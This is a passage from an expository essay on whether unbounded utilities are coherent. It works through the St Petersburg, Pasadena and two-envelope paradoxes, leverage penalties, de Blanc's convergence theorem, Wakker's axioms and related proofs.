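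Goodsell considers a "sweetened" St Petersburg game in which every prize is higher by 1, so the prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. The sweetened game gives a larger prize than the plain one however the coin lands, but its expected utility is also infinite. If expected utility represents how good gambles are, two gambles with the same expected utility are equally good, so the sweetened game would be no better than the plain one. Similarly, if Ruth had to give up a billion lives to play the plain game, its expected utility would still be infinite, so playing would be no worse than if she gave up nothing.

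A 1% chance of playing the St Petersburg game, and otherwise nothing, also has infinite expected utility, because a 1% chance of the game that stops after n tosses is worth n/100, which grows without limit as n increases. Valuing both gambles at ∞ would therefore make a 1% chance of playing as good as playing for certain. This contradicts Independence, at least if the axiom covers gambles of this kind. Playing for certain is the same as a 1% chance of playing mixed with a 99% chance of playing, and by Independence, replacing that 99% chance with nothing makes the mixture worse.

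If we keep ∞ as a value, dominance can break only some of the resulting ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant called the Petrogradskij game, which pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game unless heads first comes on the hundredth toss, when it pays 1 less. The player is almost certain to do better with this variant, but it doesn't dominate the original. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two games either, because the original has a slightly higher chance of paying 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

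Any chance of playing the St Petersburg game, however small, is better than any finite outcome for certain. The game therefore has infinite value in the sense defined earlier for outcomes, although every prize is finite. This means Ruth's values violate Continuity once the axiom covers gambles like this one. Adding an infinitely good outcome would not give her something exactly as good as the game. As Russell and Isaacs argue, anything worth more than every finite amount is better than the game, because the game is sure to pay a finite amount. If Ruth thinks an eternal life of bliss is worth more than any number of ordinary lives, she should not exchange it for a chance to play.

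Some gambles have no expected utility, even if ∞ and −∞ are allowed as values. A game that imposes losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the same probabilities, has an expected utility of −∞. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether Ruth plays the game with gains or the game with losses. The combined gamble gives 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each, 4 or −4 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. Goodsell calls it the symmetrical St Petersburg game. Its expected utility would have to be half of ∞ plus half of −∞, and this sum is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. It can't be 0, for example, because ∞ + 1 = ∞, and subtracting ∞ from both sides would then give 1 = 0. Some number systems contain infinite numbers of many different sizes, which might allow these games to have different values, but using them requires a different theory of value from one that uses real numbers and ∞.

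### The Pasadena game

The sum for the St Petersburg game grows without limit. In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) devised the Pasadena game, whose sum appears to have an ordinary finite value. A fair coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even.

| Tosses needed | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
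|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

Adding the last column from the top gives the alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … The running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783 and so on, and they approach the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2), which is about 0.693. So the game seems to be worth a little less than utility 0.7.

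But the total depends on the order of the terms. Take one gain and then two losses each time:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original series appears here exactly once. Combining each gain with the loss just after it gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10, and so on. The series becomes 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − …. Each term is half the corresponding term of the original series, so the total is half of ln 2, or about 0.347.

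We can also raise the total. We write the original series in one row and, in the row below, the same series with each term halved and zeros between the terms. Then we add the columns.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 | −1/6 | 1/7 | −1/8 | ln 2 |
| Half of it, spread out | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/8 | 1/2 × ln 2 |
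| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/7 | −1/4 | 3/2 × ln 2 |

Without the zeros, the bottom row is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, with two gains before each loss. It contains every term of the original series exactly once, but it sums to 3/2 of ln 2, or about 1.04.

This is possible because the series is conditionally convergent, which means it has a finite total in its original order but an infinite total if we ignore the minus signs. The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grow without limit, and so do the losses alone, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms of any such series can be reordered to give any total. To reach 10, for instance, we add gains until the running total passes 10, which takes about 68 million of them. Then we subtract losses until it drops below 10, add gains until it passes 10 again, and so on. The gains and losses never run out, every term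 is eventually used, and the overshoots shrink because the terms do. Other orders make the total rise or fall without limit.

Nover and Hájek reject the obvious reply that we should add the terms in the order of the tosses. They imagine the rules of the game written on a stack of cards, one for each possible result. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game is still the same. The game doesn't need a coin either. Suppose a dart lands at random on a one-metre line divided into stretches of half a metre, a quarter of a metre, an eighth, and so on, and the prize depends on which stretch it hits. The stretches could be arranged in many ways, and the dart hits only one of them, at a single moment. If gambles with the same outcomes and probabilities are equally good, the dart game is as good as the coin game, but it has no sequence of tosses to determine the order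 of the terms.

### Sums that do not settle

Even someone who insists on the order of the tosses will find games that this order doesn't help with. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, describes the alternating St Petersburg game. In the version that Goodsell uses, the player loses 2 if heads comes on the first toss, gains 4 if it comes on the second, loses 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The sum is

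−1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …

and its running totals are −1, 0, −1, 0, without end. Pairing each loss with the gain after it suggests a total of 0. Setting aside the first loss and pairing each gain with the loss after it suggests −1. No order of the terms can give a finite total, because each new term moves the running total by a full unit.

Stopping the game early doesn't help either. A version that stops after an odd number of tosses is worth −1, and one that stops after an even number is worth 0. In the St Petersburg game, the full game was worth at least as much as each shortened version, because playing on could only bring gains. Here playing on may bring enormous losses, so the shortened versions set no minimum.

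Mathematicians avoid these difficulties by restricting when an expected value exists. Sprenger and Heesen explain in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that the usual condition is that the sum must still be finite when every loss is counted as a gain of the same size. The order in which the terms are added then makes no difference to the total. One may also allow an infinite expected value when only the gains or only the losses add up to infinity. If both do, the gamble has no expected value, finite or infinite.

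| Game | Sum of gains | Sum of losses | Running total in order of tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | ∞ | 0 | grows without limit |
| Sweetened St Petersburg | ∞ | 0 | grows without limit |
| Pasadena | ∞ | −∞ | approaches ln 2 |
| Alternating St Petersburg | ∞ | −∞ | swings between −1 and 0 |

### How the trouble spreads

Even a small chance of the Pasadena game leaves an option without an expected utility. Suppose an option gives Ruth a one-in-a-million chance of the game and otherwise saves ten people. The game's gains now contribute 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, each divided by a million. Dividing by a million doesn't stop their sum from growing without limit. The same is true of the losses, so the option has no expected utility, even though it will almost certainly save ten people.

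According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek and Smithson describe the St Petersburg paradox as contagious for a similar reason. If Ruth gives any positive probability to a stranger's promise to let her play, accepting has infinite expected utility, provided that none of the other possibilities brings unlimited losses. If she also gives any positive probability to the reversed game, with losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected utility of accepting is undefined. Both results hold however small the probabilities are. Whether a reasonable person must give such possibilities a positive probability is a separate question.

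Independence can still settle some of these choices. Suppose one option saves ten people, another saves one, and each carries the same one-in-a-million chance of leading to the Pasadena game instead. Neither option has an expected utility. But they differ only in what happens if the game isn't played, so by Independence the one that saves ten is better.

This works only because the chance of playing is the same in both options. Suppose instead that one option gives a one-in-a-million chance of playing the Pasadena game, the other gives a two-in-a-million chance, and both otherwise save ten people. By independence, Ruth should prefer the smaller chance if saving ten people for certain is better than playing, and the larger chance if playing is better. She must therefore compare the Pasadena game with a sure outcome again, which expected utility cannot do.

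### Silence and contradiction

Nover and Hájek complain that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak". Baker thinks the real problem is that it assigns the Pasadena game several conflicting values, one for each order of the terms. He is right about anyone who treats the total in every order as the game's value, since she would have to value it at both 0.347 and 1.04. On the strict definition, however, none of these totals is an expected utility, so the theory assigns the game no value and does not contradict itself. Mark Colyvan has argued that the question of whether to play is badly posed, a view that Hájek and Nover reject in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). The rules give a definite probability and finite payoff for each possible result, so it is hard to see what is missing from the question.

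The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the St Petersburg game as a conflict among three claims: the game is worth more than any finite price, the player knows she will win only a finite amount, and it is irrational to knowingly pay more than one will receive. These claims conflict if she can pay an infinite price, but not if she can offer only finite prices, because whatever finite price she pays, she has some chance of winning more and so never knows in advance that she is overpaying. She may still find the recommendation to pay so much absurd, but it is not contradictory.

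Expected utility also can't rank some games that seem easy to compare. Nover and Hájek's Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it is plainly better, yet neither game has an expected utility. Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms allow any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, a result that Hájek and Nover discuss in *Complex Expectations*. Someone could therefore satisfy those axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game. Statewise dominance rules out that preference, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth should play the Pasadena game or decline, because she would gain if the first heads came on an odd-numbered toss and lose if it came on an even-numbered one.

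## Can gambles without an expected utility be ruled out?

Nothing is wrong with Ruth's ranking of simple gambles. The trouble comes from gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg and Pasadena games. If she will never face a gamble that lacks an expected utility, she might keep her unbounded utilities and ignore these games.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took this view in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". If the prizes are in dollars and the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about 1.1 trillion, the first forty possible results each add one dollar to the expected payment. All the later ones together add one more, so the game pays $41 on average. Jeffrey also imagined a government that printed whatever money it owed. Inflation would then make the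 largest prizes worth so little that the game's expected utility would be finite. He thought similar points applied to prizes that money can't buy, such as 2ⁿ more years of healthy life.

Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, replies that rational choice depends on what a person believes, not on what the bank can pay. Any positive chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so Ruth can avoid that result only by giving the offer a probability of exactly zero. Jeffrey could not easily demand this, because he held that a person need not be certain of anything outside logic and mathematics. Limiting utility would also have been awkward for him, because in his theory a person's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely only if her utilities are unbounded both above and below.

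Hájek thinks Jeffrey's best answer is a joint constraint on probabilities and utilities: if Ruth gives a game any positive probability, its prizes can't grow so fast that its expected utility is infinite. Jeffrey's axioms imply this constraint, but it oddly ties Ruth's probabilities for the coin tosses to the prizes. The chance that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and her opinion about that shouldn't depend on what someone has promised to pay her. She can keep that opinion if she instead doubts that she'll be paid, and doubts it more as the prize grows. Hájek accepts that she may do this but points out that the laws of probability don't require it.

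### How fast doubt has to grow

The St Petersburg game has a finite expected utility only if Ruth doubts the bank enough. If she is certain it will pay, each prize adds 1 to the expected utility. If she thinks it might not, each prize adds only the probability that the bank would honour it. Suppose she puts that probability at 1/n² for the prize that takes n tosses. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. If she puts it at 1/n, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Neither opinion is absurd. For a prize of 2⁴⁰, the first gives her a 1 in 1,600 chance of being paid, and the second gives her a 1 in 40 chance.

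Goodsell objects to Jeffrey on these grounds. An expected utility can fail to exist whenever probabilities fall too slowly as the stakes rise, even if there is no coin to toss and no bank to guarantee the prizes. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1/n chance that the future will contain at least n billion happy lives. The table compares this belief with one in which the probabilities fall faster.

| Future happy lives | Chance if it falls like 1/n | Chance if it falls like 1/n² |
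|---|---|---|
| at least 1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| at least 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| at least 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| at least 10¹⁸ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Expected number | infinite | about 1.64 billion |

To find the expected number, in whole billions, we add the chance of at least one billion, the chance of at least two billion, and so on. For the 1/n belief, this sum is again 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If Ruth values lives equally and holds this belief, every option has infinite expected utility, even when she is deciding what to have for lunch. If her beliefs about lives of suffering have the same shape, the expected utility of every option is undefined.

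Goodsell compares the number of happy lives with the total mass of gold in the universe or the number of stars. If Jeffrey's argument showed that the number of lives must have a finite expected value, a similar argument should show the same about gold, and it would be surprising to learn this from decision theory. Goodsell doesn't claim that our actions have undefined expected utilities. He thinks physics might be relevant to whether they do, and that decision theory shouldn't depend on the answer.

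Frank Hong and Martin Smith would exclude these beliefs by giving probability 1 to whatever a person knows, including some limit on the stakes. This in effect sets some small probabilities to zero. Goodsell objects using the example of an ordinary dart throw. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, the board contains infinitely many separate regions that each have some chance of being hit. A gamble that yields utility 1/p whenever the dart hits a region with chance p has infinite expected utility, and Hong and Smith would have to show that nobody could face it.

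### De Blanc's theorem

For one kind of idealised reasoner, probabilities always fall too slowly. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent in an unknown environment. The agent's actions are whole numbers, the environment answers each with another whole number, and the agent has a utility for every answer. It has tried finitely many actions so far. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

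- The agent gives positive probability to every way the environment could work that a computer program can calculate and that fits the results so far.
- A computable rule assigns each program a positive number, and the hypothesis that the program describes is at least that probable.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute size is always at least as great as some computable function that is itself unbounded. Any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate qualifies.

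The result depends on short programs being able to produce enormous numbers. In Python, the eleven characters 10\*\*10\*\*100, which take up 88 bits, stand for a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If each extra bit halves the minimum probability of a hypothesis, those 88 bits divide it by about 3 × 10²⁶, a tiny factor compared with the number they describe.

In the proof, we list all programs in order and pick any action k that the agent hasn't tried. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs produces from k, leaving out programs that never stop. For any computable function f, B(j) is greater than f(j) for infinitely many j. Otherwise, we could write a program that uses its own position in the list to produce a number larger than B's value at that position, which contradicts the definition of B.

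De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats the known results for the actions already tried. For any other action, it gives the first answer whose utility is at least as large, in absolute size, as the program's output for k. So for each j, one of the hypotheses built from the first j programs gives k a utility of size B(j) or more. That hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j), where q is a computable function, and B(j) exceeds q(j) infinitely often. Each time it does, the hypothesis contributes a term of absolute size at least 1 to the sum for the expected utility of k, so the sum has infinitely many such terms and cannot converge.

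Since k could be any untried action, no untried action has a finite expected utility unless utility is bounded, in which case they all do. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to agents that act over time and care about the whole sequence of their perceptions. If utility is computable, the expected utility of every policy is undefined when utility is unbounded both above and below, and infinite or undefined when it is unbounded in only one direction.

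Ruth is very different from these agents. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which gives some probability to every computable environment. Ruth might give no probability to the laws of physics lapsing for a single day next spring, although a program could describe that. De Blanc lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as one way to avoid the conclusion of his 2009 theorem. He also questions his own assumption that utility depends on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family and friends instead of caring about them. Ruth cares about lives she will never observe, so the theorem doesn't apply to her directly. It also doesn't cover some uncomputable utility functions, and de Blanc gives an example that is unbounded but has finite expected values.

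The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption about minimum probabilities. We must be able to calculate the minimum from the program alone, without knowing what the program produces or whether it ever stops. Someone who makes a hypothesis less probable because its stakes are high may violate this assumption, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

More recently, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) avoids the problem at the outset. It allows AIXI to have many different utility functions but requires them to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of history must almost settle the utility of the whole. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function is always bounded. Wyeth and Hutter's own reason for requiring continuity is that an agent without it may have no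 best policy. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1 − 1/t at time t. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. Ruth's utilities fail the requirement for a different reason, since any finite stretch of history leaves open how many more lives there will be.

### Choosing which gambles to admit

Ruth could instead restrict the gambles that her values have to rank. The simplest restriction admits only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, since every such gamble has an expected utility. One might defend this on physical grounds, since the part of the universe that we can affect may have only finitely many possible histories. But if there are only finitely many outcomes in total, one of them has the highest utility, so utility is bounded. To keep her utilities unbounded, Ruth must say that there are infinitely many outcomes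 but that each gamble can lead to only finitely many of them.

It is difficult to maintain that we only face gambles with finitely many outcomes. Suppose Ruth might face any of infinitely many choices during her life, each with only finitely many outcomes. When her parents decided how to raise her, they influenced what she would do in each of those choices, so their decision had infinitely many possible outcomes. The restriction also excludes harmless gambles. A game that gives one extra life for each toss of a fair coin, up to and including the first heads, has infinitely many outcomes but an expected value of two extra lives.

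A more generous rule admits every gamble whose expected utility is finite even when we count losses as gains of the same size. If Ruth mixes two such gambles, the mixture also qualifies, and a gamble that qualifies still does after she learns something that had a positive probability. However, a mixture of infinitely many such gambles may not qualify. For example, a prize of 2ⁿ lives for certain qualifies for every n, but mixing these prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces the St Petersburg game. Someone who defends unbounded utility in this way must therefore deny that every infinite mixture of acceptable gambles is acceptable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require infinite mixtures to be acceptable, because its axioms mix only two gambles at a time.

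But those axioms don't show that expected utility is the right way to rank the additional gambles. Wakker (1993) supplies that justification in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. Savage's axioms unexpectedly imply that utility is bounded. Wakker attributes this to the requirement that a person rank every gamble anyone could define, and his version of Savage's theorem relaxes only that requirement. Toulet had already relaxed it in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986), but Wakker found that the paper left many problems open.

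Wakker's main new condition is truncation-continuity. It requires that if a gamble is better than some simple gamble, it is still better after we cap it at a high enough level, replacing every outcome above that level with one at that level. Likewise, if a gamble is worse than some simple gamble, it must still be worse after we replace every outcome below a low enough level with one at that level. For example, the game that gives one life per toss is worth 2, so it is better than 1.9 lives for certain. If we cap it at five lives, it is worth 1.9375 and is still better.

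Suppose Ruth judged the Pasadena game to be as good as utility 0 for certain. It would then be better than utility −1, so some capped version would also have to be better than −1. But capping the game makes its expected gains finite while its expected losses still add up without limit, so every capped version has an expected utility of −∞ and is worse than any simple gamble. So she can't both give the Pasadena game an ordinary value and satisfy truncation-continuity.

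The St Petersburg game passes this test because, with a high enough cap, it is still better than any given simple gamble. Wakker's central theorem excludes the game by also requiring every admitted gamble to be exactly as good as some simple gamble. Together with transitivity, completeness among the admitted gambles and a form of dominance, these conditions extend an expected-utility ranking from simple gambles to every other gamble Ruth admits. The theorem covers normal distributions (bell curves) over utilities with no limit in either direction.

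A more permissive revision of Savage's axioms starts with simple gambles and adds others as limits of them. It includes the St Petersburg game, with infinite utility, but excludes games like Pasadena, whose approximations have no single limit. The approach is modeled on integration in calculus, where some functions have no integral and nobody concludes from this that the real numbers must be bounded. The drawback is that the St Petersburg game again ranks only equal to its sweetened version.

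A critic might object that it is easy to satisfy principles by refusing to apply them to the difficult cases, just as one could "solve" a voting paradox by excluding the elections that cause it. A defender can reply that Savage's own axioms exclude even more. They require utility to be bounded, so no game can have prizes whose utilities double forever, or even rise by 1 with each toss. That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects unbounded utility on Savage's authority. It doesn't help Ruth if she holds the 1/n belief about future lives, because Wakker's theorem then covers none of the options she actually has.

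### Penalties for high stakes

For the theorem to apply, Ruth needs beliefs that make very high stakes improbable enough. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to have such beliefs, in response to Pascal's mugging. If one person's decision determines the fate of N people, only about one in N of the people in that situation is the one who decides. So before looking at other evidence, Ruth should divide the probability that she is the one who decides by about N, an adjustment called a leverage penalty.

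Suppose a mugger asks Ruth for five dollars and promises to save N lives. Setting aside the number of lives, she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that he is telling the truth.

| Lives promised | Chance without penalty | Expected lives saved | Chance with penalty | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
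| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

With the penalty, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If five dollars given to a good charity saves a thousandth of a life on average, Ruth should give it to the charity. The penalty also makes the sum over all such stories converge. Dividing by N and then multiplying by N cancel out, so each story adds only its probability without the penalty, and those probabilities add up to at most 1.

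Evidence causes a difficulty. Suppose the mugger does something that is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. His promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives now has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, and a promise to save 10¹² would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Either promise is worth a thousand lives on average, so Ruth should now pay him, even though she remains all but certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* shows the difficulty for belief. A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, the same number as in the Python example, and then snaps his fingers and produces a giant silhouette. If Ruth started with a probability below one in a googolplex, she would apparently have to go on thinking the offer was bogus. She would need about 10⁹⁹ observations, each a billion times more likely if the stranger were telling the truth, before she believed him.

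*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing him. It concedes that penalties of this sort don't eliminate every long shot and that new evidence can outweigh them. Adopting them makes fanaticism much less demanding in practice, but doesn't amount to rejecting it.

A more basic problem for someone with Ruth's values is that the penalty applies to her own influence, while her utilities depend on how many happy lives there are, whoever brings them about. If the universe could contain one person whose decision affects 10¹⁰⁰ others, it could also contain 10¹⁰⁰ people who make ordinary decisions. Hanson's argument gives her no reason to think this second universe is improbable, since nobody in it has an unusual position. So she can accept the whole penalty and keep the 1/n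 belief about the number of happy lives, and the expected utility of everything she might do will still be infinite. If people in a vast universe reason as she does, her choice may even be correlated with an enormous number of similar choices, which would make the stakes of an ordinary decision vast.

Even if Ruth finds probabilities that give all her real options an expected utility, she has only learned that certain gambles are unlikely to come up. Her reflected values are supposed to determine what would be better if they did. She measured her utilities using imagined cases, judging that a 1/n chance of n extra lives was as good as one extra life for certain. She made that judgement for every n, including numbers of lives she may be sure no one will ever offer her. It would be arbitrary to trust her judgement about each of those gambles but refuse to consider the St Petersburg game because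 no bank could pay for it.

Even if Ruth is sure that she will never play the game, she already judges it better than a guarantee of any finite number of lives, because she can compare it with versions that stop after n tosses. This counts against a defender of restricted beliefs who replies that Ruth is free to think about the game but that her values may not cover it.

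## Which principles of rational choice do unbounded values contradict?

If utility is unbounded, several sets of plausible principles are internally inconsistent. Most of the proofs extend the sure-thing principle, or something like it, to infinitely many cases. Further rules might rank the gambles that expected utility leaves unranked, but they can't remove these contradictions.

### The countable sure-thing principle

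The countable sure-thing principle extends the ordinary one to questions whose answers form an endless list, each with a positive probability, such as how many tosses a coin will take to land heads. If one gamble is at least as good as another given each answer, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some answer, it is better overall.

The principle is attractive because, if Ruth knows she will prefer one gamble to another whatever she learns, she seems to have no reason to wait for the news. She also can't keep the first half of the principle and drop the second. Suppose one gamble is at least as good as another given every answer, and better if the answer is seven. By the first half, the first gamble is at least as good given that the answer is not seven. Whether the answer is seven is a yes-or-no question, so by the ordinary sure-thing principle, the first gamble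 is better overall.

### The first-toss and second-toss games

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and Ruth can choose between two St Petersburg games. In the first-toss game, which is the usual one, the prize is 2ⁿ lives if the first heads comes on toss n. The second-toss game has the same prizes but starts counting at the second toss.

Both games give the same prizes with the same probabilities. By stochastic equivalence, they are equally good.

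Now suppose Ruth learns that it took n tosses to get heads, counting from the second toss. The second-toss game then pays 2ⁿ lives for certain, while the first-toss game still depends on the first toss. If that toss was heads, the first-toss game pays 2 lives. If it was tails, the first heads came on toss n + 1, so the game pays 2ⁿ⁺¹. The average of these two payoffs is 2ⁿ + 1.

| Tosses needed, counting from the second | Second-toss game | First-toss game | Average of first-toss game |
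|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 or 2,048 | 1,025 |

Whatever n is, the first-toss game is worth one more life, so the countable sure-thing principle implies that it is better overall. This contradicts the conclusion that the games are equally good.

Goodsell derives this contradiction from seven assumptions. Nearly all of them have opponents:

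- Betterness is transitive. Larry Temkin has explored theories that deny this.
- The ranking is complete. Kenny Easwaran, Luc Lauwers and Christopher Meacham think completeness fails for gambles like these.
- Every way of attaching outcomes to sequences of tosses gives a gamble that the ranking must cover. Jeffrey and Frank Hong reject this.
- The ordinary sure-thing principle is true. Buchak rejects it.
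- Utility is unbounded. Savage and the economist Barry Nalebuff reject this.
- Stochastic equivalence is true. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject it for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as do Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, and all of them deny that the two games are equally good.
- The countable sure-thing principle is true. Vann McGee, Franz Dietrich and Christian List, and Meacham reject it.

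Goodsell also places Russell and Isaacs among the opponents of unbounded utility, but they end their paper unsure what to think.

Goodsell proves that the other six assumptions are consistent without the countable sure-thing principle. The principle is also consistent with the remaining assumptions if utility is bounded. So the choice is mainly between rejecting the principle and rejecting unbounded utility, unless completeness or stochastic equivalence should be rejected instead.

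Many critics of completeness and stochastic equivalence object to them only for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell therefore gives another proof, which applies both principles only to simple gambles. It adds a third St Petersburg game, played with a different coin. Suppose Ruth learns how long the longer of two runs was, the run in the first-toss game or the run with the new coin, but not which run it was. If the longer run took two tosses, there are three possibilities:

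| First-toss game pays | New game pays | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/5 |

Each game now gives a 2/5 chance of 2 lives and a 3/5 chance of 4, so these simple gambles are equally good. The same holds for every length, so by the countable sure-thing principle the first-toss game is exactly as good as the new game. So is the second-toss game, for the same reason. By transitivity, the first-toss and second-toss games are equally good, yet the countable sure-thing principle still implies that the first-toss game is better. This argument applies stochastic equivalence only to simple gambles, so doubting it only for infinite gambles doesn't avoid the contradiction.

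### The two-envelope paradox

These arguments come from a puzzle that Nalebuff published in 1989. Two sealed envelopes contain money, one twice as much as the other. Someone opens one and finds 100. She reasons that the other is equally likely to contain 50 or 200, which averages 125, so she should swap. But she would have reasoned the same way whatever she had found, so apparently she should have preferred the other envelope even before opening this one.

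This version of the reasoning is mistaken, because no assignment of probabilities makes the other envelope equally likely to contain the larger or the smaller amount whatever she finds. John Broome devised a version without the mistake. Suppose the envelopes contain utilities 1 and 2 with probability 1/3, 2 and 4 with probability 2/9, 4 and 8 with probability 4/27, and so on, with each pair two-thirds as likely as the one before. If she finds 1, the other envelope must contain 2. If she finds a larger amount x, there is a 2/5 chance that the other contains 2x and a 3/5 chance that it contains x/2, for an average of 1.1x. So she should swap whatever she finds. By the countable sure-thing principle, the other envelope is therefore better than hers even before she looks, but the same argument also shows that hers is better than the other.

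Russell and Isaacs reach the same result with two St Petersburg games played with different coins. The first game always pays a finite number of lives, and the second game, while still unplayed, is better than any finite number. The second game is therefore better than the first, and by the same reasoning the first is better than the second. The argument requires completeness only among simple gambles, so it also applies to people who think that many infinite gambles are incomparable.

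Their paper restates the countable principle for gambles described only by their probabilities, and calls it Countable Independence. Suppose two mixtures each combine infinitely many gambles in the same proportions. If each gamble in the first mixture is at least as good as the matching gamble in the second, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second. It is better if at least one of its gambles with positive probability is better than the matching one.

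The St Petersburg game by itself violates Countable Independence. It is a mixture of its prizes, in proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself in those proportions, since a gamble that always leads to the St Petersburg game is just the St Petersburg game. The game is better than any of its prizes, so each copy is better than the matching prize. Countable Independence then implies that the mixture of copies is better than the mixture of prizes, which means the game is better than itself.

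### A proof that assumes no utilities

All these arguments start from someone who already ranks simple gambles by expected utility. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a short proof that doesn't. It assumes no utility function, and "better" doesn't have to be complete or even transitive. The proof uses two principles:

- Antisymmetry: no two gambles are each better than the other. It follows that no gamble is better than itself.
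- Dominance: if each part of one mixture is better than the matching part of another with the same proportions, the first mixture is better, even if there are infinitely many parts.

Let X₀ be a baseline outcome, and let X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on be outcomes that are each more than twice as good as the last, relative to X₀. In terms of gambles, this means that an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁ for certain, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂ for certain, and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is also better than X₀ for certain. For Ruth, the outcomes could be 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 extra lives, continuing in the same way. Now consider the gamble

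G = 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Its chance of X₀ is 1/2, which is the same as 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …. We can split that chance into these pieces and pair each piece with an equal chance of one of the other outcomes:

G = 1/2 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁) + 1/4 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂) + 1/8 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄) + …

Both lines describe the same gamble. In each, X₀ has a total probability of 1/2, X₁ has 1/4, X₂ has 1/8, and so on. The table compares the parts of the two lines, using Ruth's numbers of lives.

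| Proportion | Part in the first line | Part in the second line | Average of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ (0 lives) | X₀ or X₁ (0 or 1) | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | X₁ (1 life) | X₀ or X₂ (0 or 3) | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | X₂ (3 lives) | X₀ or X₄ (0 or 7) | 3.5 |
| 1/16 | X₄ (7 lives) | X₀ or X₈ (0 or 15) | 7.5 |

Every part in the second line is better than the matching part in the first, so Dominance implies that G is better than itself. This contradicts Antisymmetry.

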